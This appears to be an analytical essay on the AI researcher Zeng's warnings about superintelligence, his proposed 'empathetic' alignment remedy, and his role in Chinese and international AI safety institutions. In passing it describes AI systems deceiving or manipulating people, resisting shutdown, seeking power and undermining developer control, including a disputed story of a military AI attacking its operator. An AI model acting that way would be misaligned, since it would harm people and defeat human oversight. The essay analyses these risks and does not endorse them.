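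Zeng discussed superintelligence with Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026). The dialogue appeared on 9 January and still listed Zeng at the Institute of Automation, which suggests that he moved to Renmin University later. China Daily then published English excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026). The excerpts begin with a recent open letter calling for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence, but do not indicate whether Zeng signed it.

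In the dialogue, Zeng asked what would happen if a superintelligence that people hoped would be "superaltruistic" turned out to be "super-malevolent". Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the error. Zeng thought one country might build the first superintelligence alone but would need other countries to make it safe for everyone. Zeng preferred slowing down to risking an irreversible mistake, which is a more direct call for restraint than anything in the 2023 briefing. This preference also follows from the earlier claim that a solution may take decades, if a superintelligence could arrive sooner.

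Zeng sounded calmer about short-term risks than he had in 2023. He said developers could deal with private data leaks and disinformation through repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation. He did not list extinction among the short-term risks in the excerpts.

Zeng returned to this argument at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. According to 观察者网, Zeng said that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always been present, because people had not found a way to stop AI from exploiting their weaknesses. This is almost the same wording as the published 2023 text. In three years, Zeng had not added a probability or an explanation of how manipulation would lead to extinction.

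Zeng also argued that nobody will ever build a mathematically safe AI, and that people should therefore never use AI to make decisions for them. That conclusion is too strong, because no aircraft or medicine is perfectly safe either, and people use both once the risk is low enough for the purpose. Zeng then gave a better reason for caution, which is that people who give up responsibility for their own actions, starting by letting AI agents act for them, have already begun to lose control.

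Zeng's count of 176 harmful behaviours, most of them not yet seen in models, came later that month and is hard to check. 招, 刘 and 孔 attribute it to Zeng's research team but do not name a paper, list the models or describe a test, and the team does not appear to have published a study behind it. Without the method, nobody can tell how hard the researchers tried to provoke the behaviours they did not see. Zeng says models behave badly because AI mirrors human society, and that their behaviour reflects the statistics of internet text rather than values they have formed for themselves. This explanation makes it plausible that more of the behaviours will appear, but it does not connect any of them to extinction.

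### Zeng's remedy

Zeng's proposed solution is to build AI that cares about people. Most developers now rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Zeng and colleagues expect this to fail with a superintelligence, because people cannot reliably judge the work of something much cleverer than they are. They also argue that this method teaches a system only what people call good and bad, but not why.

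Zeng and colleagues propose two kinds of alignment, meaning methods for making an AI's behaviour fit human intentions and values. The first is imposed from outside, through red lines that the system may not cross, automated tests for conflicts with human values, and people who make the final decision. The second develops within the system, which first acquires a sense of itself, including its own experiences and the effects of its actions. It then learns to take another's perspective, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, and to feel something like another's distress. They expect moral intuition to grow out of this, as they think it did in mammals whose care for their young gradually widened to kin and group. They want developers to begin while people can still control AI.

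The proposal is consistent with Zeng's complaint about "I think". Zeng objected in 2023 because current models have no self, and now wants researchers to build one. The proposal is harder to reconcile with Zeng's insistence in July 2026 that AI should remain a tool. Zeng and colleagues expect a superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and they want humans to revise their own values together with it. They call this "super co-alignment" and admit that it would not guarantee harmony.

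Zeng's group tested part of the idea in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which Zeng co-wrote. They built a small grid world based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child inside. A simple software agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. The task gives it no points for freeing a figure trapped in a vat and no penalty for breaking vats needlessly.

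The researchers then added two rewards of their own. While it practises, the agent learns how valuable each situation would be under many randomly generated scoring rules. It compares each possible action with doing nothing. An action that lowers these values for the agent itself brings a damage penalty. The agent then repeats the comparison from the trapped figure's position, and an action that raises the values there earns an empathy bonus. The agent can fall into a vat itself, so it learns from experience that being trapped is bad. The researchers combine the parts as follows, with α and β as adjustable weights:

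total reward = (task reward − α × damage penalty + β × empathy bonus) ÷ ((α + β) / 2)

In the four layouts with a trapped figure, the full agent rescued the figure at least 99.5% of the time. An agent with only the task reward did so 98.7% of the time in one layout, but only because the vat stood on its shortest path. In the other three, it rescued the figure at most 3.5% of the time. In the two layouts with nobody to save, the full agent left 99% of the vats standing in one and about two-thirds in the other.

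The experiment shows that programmers can make an agent helpful without telling it what help looks like in each case, but it is weak evidence for the larger theory. The researchers wrote the empathy bonus and chose its weight, so the agent's concern for others came from its designers, much like the outside rules that Zeng considers insufficient. Tong and colleagues concede that the setting was too simple and that their method does not depend on the agent understanding morality. They did not test whether a more capable system would keep its concern for others once it could rewrite its own goals.

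The remedy may also create new dangers. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a good theory of mind could use it to deceive and manipulate people, exploiting the weakness Zeng warned the Security Council about. They answer that outside supervision must accompany inner alignment, but they had turned to inner alignment because they expected outside supervision to fail against a superintelligence.

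A self-aware AI would also raise a moral problem. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a study of how to measure awareness and related abilities in language models, says that if models had a high level of awareness or even consciousness, copying, retraining or shutting them down would become morally significant. It advises against training models that focus exclusively on awareness until the science and the safeguards are much better. This advice does not rule out Zeng's programme, because Zeng wants to combine awareness with empathy and outside rules. But the more successfully developers give an AI a self, the harder it becomes to justify switching it off when something goes wrong.

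## Zeng's case for a shared safety network, and what was built

At Bletchley Park, Zeng proposed a network of national AI safety institutes because some failures of advanced models are hard to predict. Zeng returned to this point at a seminar in Beijing on 3 September 2024. China Daily quoted Zeng as saying that preventing AI risks was "not about countries competing for international influence", because each country faces risks that it cannot fully anticipate.

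The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports Zeng's case. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) puts the number of OpenAI agents involved at 700, yet OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. A leading developer had missed a failure of its own models, and developers worldwide use the platform they broke into.

The argument is weaker as a case for including every country. The United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). New kinds of failure will therefore probably begin in one of those two countries. Most other governments need to hear about a danger in time to respond, which is much cheaper than testing frontier models themselves.

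### The case for starting with allies

Liz Truss had put allies first when she objected to China's invitation. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Michael Frank reported a milder version of this position from an unnamed policymaker, in which governments would agree on basic principles and a common language, "starting with likeminded allies and working outward". China might eventually join under this approach, so the dispute is partly about the order in which countries join.

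The best argument for this order is that a serious safety test produces dangerous information. To find out whether a model can help attack a power grid, testers have to look for an attack that would work, and their results could help a hostile government. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that American policymakers were sceptical of technical cooperation with China partly because it might improve capabilities with military uses. The United States had also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which tests models for safety, on a trade blacklist.

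American security agencies have since become more involved in overseeing frontier models. Tanner and colleagues reported that an executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for deciding which models need special attention. Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The Treasury and the security agencies are in charge, while the standards agency that houses the American safety institute is only consulted. Officials would find it hard to share findings from a classified process, even with allies.

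Commercial rivalry adds to the distrust. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown on safety grounds, but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

These are strong reasons not to share detailed test methods with a rival, but much weaker reasons not to share warnings, because a government can report that a model has escaped from a test environment without explaining how. The allies-first plan also depends on the group admitting other countries later, and three years after the summit it had not admitted China.

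### Zeng's roles at the UN

Zeng had told the Security Council in July 2023 that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. That October, the Secretary-General named him to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts asked to recommend how the world should govern the technology. Members served in a personal capacity, so Zeng did not formally represent China.

The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. Its seven recommendations included an independent scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards and a fund to help poorer countries. The experts did not recommend an international agency with enforcement powers, though they thought states might need one if the risks grew. Within days, UN members committed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, and the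 General Assembly later set up both.

The panel has 40 members, and Zeng does not appear to be one of them. It presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at the first meeting of the dialogue, where all 193 UN member states had a seat. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Tanner and colleagues reported that some participants in a later expert discussion found the Geneva talks abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027.

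Zeng's other UN work dealt more with ethics than with frontier safety. Zeng sat on the expert group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and on the World Health Organization group that produced guidance on AI in health the same year.

According to Yenching Academy, Zeng called the UN the only legitimate institution in which all countries have equitable representation in a November 2025 lecture. Zeng acknowledged that the UN was inefficient and short of resources, and wanted it to coordinate other efforts instead of replacing them. Zeng warned that global AI governance might fail, and advised countries to agree on specific solutions, such as technical standards for privacy, instead of pursuing a single system of governance.

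The Chinese government's position is much the same. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and a Chinese proposal from February 2025 both favour the UN, which the latter describes as "the central platform for governance consultations". At Bletchley Park, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, also called for an international AI organisation under the UN, as CSIS noted.

The UN is the only body in this field that can give every country a voice, but it does not test frontier models. The companies and national institutes that test them would still have to agree to share their results.

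### A network of institutes without China

In May 2024, governments meeting in Seoul agreed to link their safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They planned to work together on research, testing and common guidance, and have since run joint tests of models. The network is close to what Zeng proposed, except that China is not a member.

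Just before the San Francisco meeting, Gao Longxu (高隆绪, 2024) of Tsinghua University warned in *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* that the network would deepen the division into rival blocs. Gao expected Western countries to share technology within a core group while others faced stricter checks and technical barriers. Gao also feared that countries would compete to hold summits and publish principles that nobody enforced. This forecast is not evidence of how the network has behaved, and Kenya's membership fits poorly with a purely Western bloc. But Gao was right that the network would leave China to organise outside it.

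The network soon had trouble with its first chair, the United States. The Trump administration put opportunity ahead of safety, and the founding director of the American institute resigned. Singer and colleagues reported that the United States had promised the network $11 million, of which $3.8 million was to come through the country's foreign aid agency, which the administration had largely dismantled. In June 2025, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

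The network dropped "safety" from its name that December, renaming itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name may suit governments that dislike talk of AI risk, but China still does not appear to have joined.

### Zeng's part in China's safety institutes

Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In a UN speech that September, Zeng showed a slide about a national research network that would be roughly equivalent to a safety institute. At the time, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's official safety institute. Zeng went on to lead the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which Singer and colleagues compare to a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Beijing-AISI appears to test Chinese models.

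China's national counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. It connects existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, BAAI and government research centres, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. Singer and colleagues name Zeng as one of four notable figures who helped build it. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that warns about superintelligence, lists Zeng among CnAISDA's leaders. MIRI dates the founding to June 2025, but the detailed account of the Paris launch is better evidence for February.

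CnAISDA is very different from the institutes that Zeng had heard Britain and the United States announce. The British institute tests frontier models and began with more than 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year. In mid-2025, CnAISDA had no apparent staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its main function was to represent China in discussions abroad. Some of its member organisations tested models, including for catastrophic risks, but the quality of that work was sometimes unclear.

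Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. If so, Zeng's statement that safety is not about influence is a better description of how governments should behave than of how they do, though it may still describe his own motives. Several of the scientists involved had warned about catastrophic risks for years, and they needed an organisation that the government would accept.

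### Two newer organisations

On 29 October 2025, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR-Net) in Beijing. ANSO (2025), the alliance of science organisations that hosted the launch, described it as an open platform for research collaboration, particularly with the Global South. The founders also released a document on scholars' duties to advance basic science, guard ethical values, advise policymakers and help the public understand AI. AIR-Net connects Chinese and Western researchers, but the announcement does not mention shared testing or incident reporting.

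The Chinese government's project is larger. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries met in Shanghai in July 2026 to sign the agreement establishing it. Its tentative headquarters is also in Shanghai, and Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation.

Chen Baihui (陈柏珲), who heads a digital economy institute in Singapore, told Xinhua that such a body is needed because rules made by a few countries or companies would not represent the world. Chen also argued that countries lacking computing power, data and trained staff need help before they can govern AI. Such help would address a weakness in Zeng's original proposal, since an institute in every country would achieve little if most of them could not afford to test anything. But it is too early to tell whether the organisation will pay for safety work, and Tanner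 and colleagues see it as a sign of a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

### Joint statements by scientists

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Zeng as a signatory of the next two IDAIS statements after Ditchley Park. In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for emergency agreements between countries, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also encouraged states to support AI safety institutes.

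The list of signatories from Shanghai in July 2025 includes Ó hÉigeartaigh but not Zeng. The signatories warned that some AI systems could already undermine their developers' control. Zeng may not have attended, so the omission is not evidence of disagreement. It is unclear whether Zeng signed the London statement of April 2026. Neither Tsinghua AIR's report of the meeting, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), nor Tsinghua IIIS's, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), mentions Zeng.

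The London statement is the most practical of the series. Its signatories expected people with few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked leading AI powers, especially the United States and China, to develop their own testing capacity and share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks with other countries. They also wanted a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, requiring models above a certain level of capability to be tested before release.

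Zeng also co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo with 30 authors that proposes two tracks for future summits. A core group of leading AI countries, with the main companies, would discuss the most advanced systems and choose the hosts. A wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. The core group would include China because of its AI capability, but would not be open to every country. The memo also recommends regular contact with the UN and the institutes' network. Its authors did not have to agree with every recommendation, so Zeng's co-authorship does not show that he had given up on a network open to all.

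### Warning other countries about incidents

In November 2026, Zeng asked for a system for countries to tell one another about safety incidents. 邢 reported that Zeng did not want the same serious danger to spread from country to country, or each country to "reinvent the wheel" by building its own safeguards from scratch. Within each country, Zeng wanted the government to warn companies of hidden dangers as a public service.

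Zeng had already called for safety authorities to set up incident reporting when he signed the Venice statement in 2024, which is reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The United States had also proposed a notification system to China six weeks before Zeng's interview. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that proposal on 20 September, but said only that it would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security. Zeng's proposal is broader, because it would include more countries and help them learn from one another's mistakes.

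Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system would require the two governments only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. He suggested named contacts, a common way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the system was easily achievable but questioned whether the governments would use it well. One bad precedent is from 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

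Harjani also pointed out that the plan leaves out companies. This is a serious gap, because companies usually learn of an incident first. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to discover the July attack before any government could warn another about it. A government hotline won't help much unless companies must report incidents to their own governments quickly.

Somebody must also check the incident reports that countries share. During the 2025 visit to Peking University, Zeng described what Yenching Academy records as a "true case" of a military AI, ordered to eliminate targets at all costs, that tried to attack the officer stopping it. This closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and then withdrew, explaining that it had been a thought experiment. If Zeng meant the same story, it shows why countries need verified incident records as well as fast warnings.

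### What crosses the divide between China and the West

Few of these efforts exchange the information that Zeng's network would need.

| Effort | Who takes part | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Test methods and results, among members |
| Beijing-AISI | A Beijing institute | Apparently tests Chinese models, with no known exchange of results with Western institutes |
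| CnAISDA | Chinese institutions | Proposals and contacts abroad |
| IDAIS | Chinese and Western scientists | Joint statements |
| AIR-Net | Researchers from China, Britain and elsewhere | Research contacts and a statement |
| UN panel and dialogue | Experts from all regions, and all UN members | A review of evidence, and discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | No record yet |
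| US–China notification system | The two governments, if they agree | Incident warnings, as proposed in September 2026 |

The clearest exception is a joint project between Singapore and BAAI on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Singer and colleagues mention it only briefly, but it shows that a member of the institutes' network can do technical work with a Chinese organisation. It is weak evidence that American and Chinese institutes could do the same, because Singapore is neither a Western country nor a rival of China.

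Without joining a network, Chinese researchers can still read whatever the British institute publishes. CSIS reported that the institute intended to share its work with "friends and competitors alike". But publication works poorly for urgent dangers, which testers may have to keep secret until someone fixes them.

### Whether the Bletchley Declaration was weak

Governments could form a research network without China and still keep to the text of the Declaration. The Declaration promises an "internationally inclusive" network, but under the full passage, which ITPro quoted, the network would include and complement "existing and new multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration". Plurilateral collaboration is cooperation within a limited group of countries. The promise therefore does not necessarily answer ITPro's doubts about the agreement, which rested partly on Zeng's request for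 more cooperation.

They did more to keep the promise on research. At the summit, Britain commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report and chose Bengio to lead it. The report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Zeng served on its expert advisory panel, and Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior adviser. Chinese institutions also contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers how to test AI systems and assess the risk of losing control of them.

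ITPro also treated the new American institute as a sign that the United States was pursuing its own agenda. But Singer and colleagues found that the British and American institutes made leading Chinese experts want one too, so national institutes helped spread the idea that Zeng was asking governments to adopt. ITPro was right that the Declaration was weak, but Zeng's request was poor evidence of that. A year later, governments created a network of institutes that did not include China, which is better evidence.
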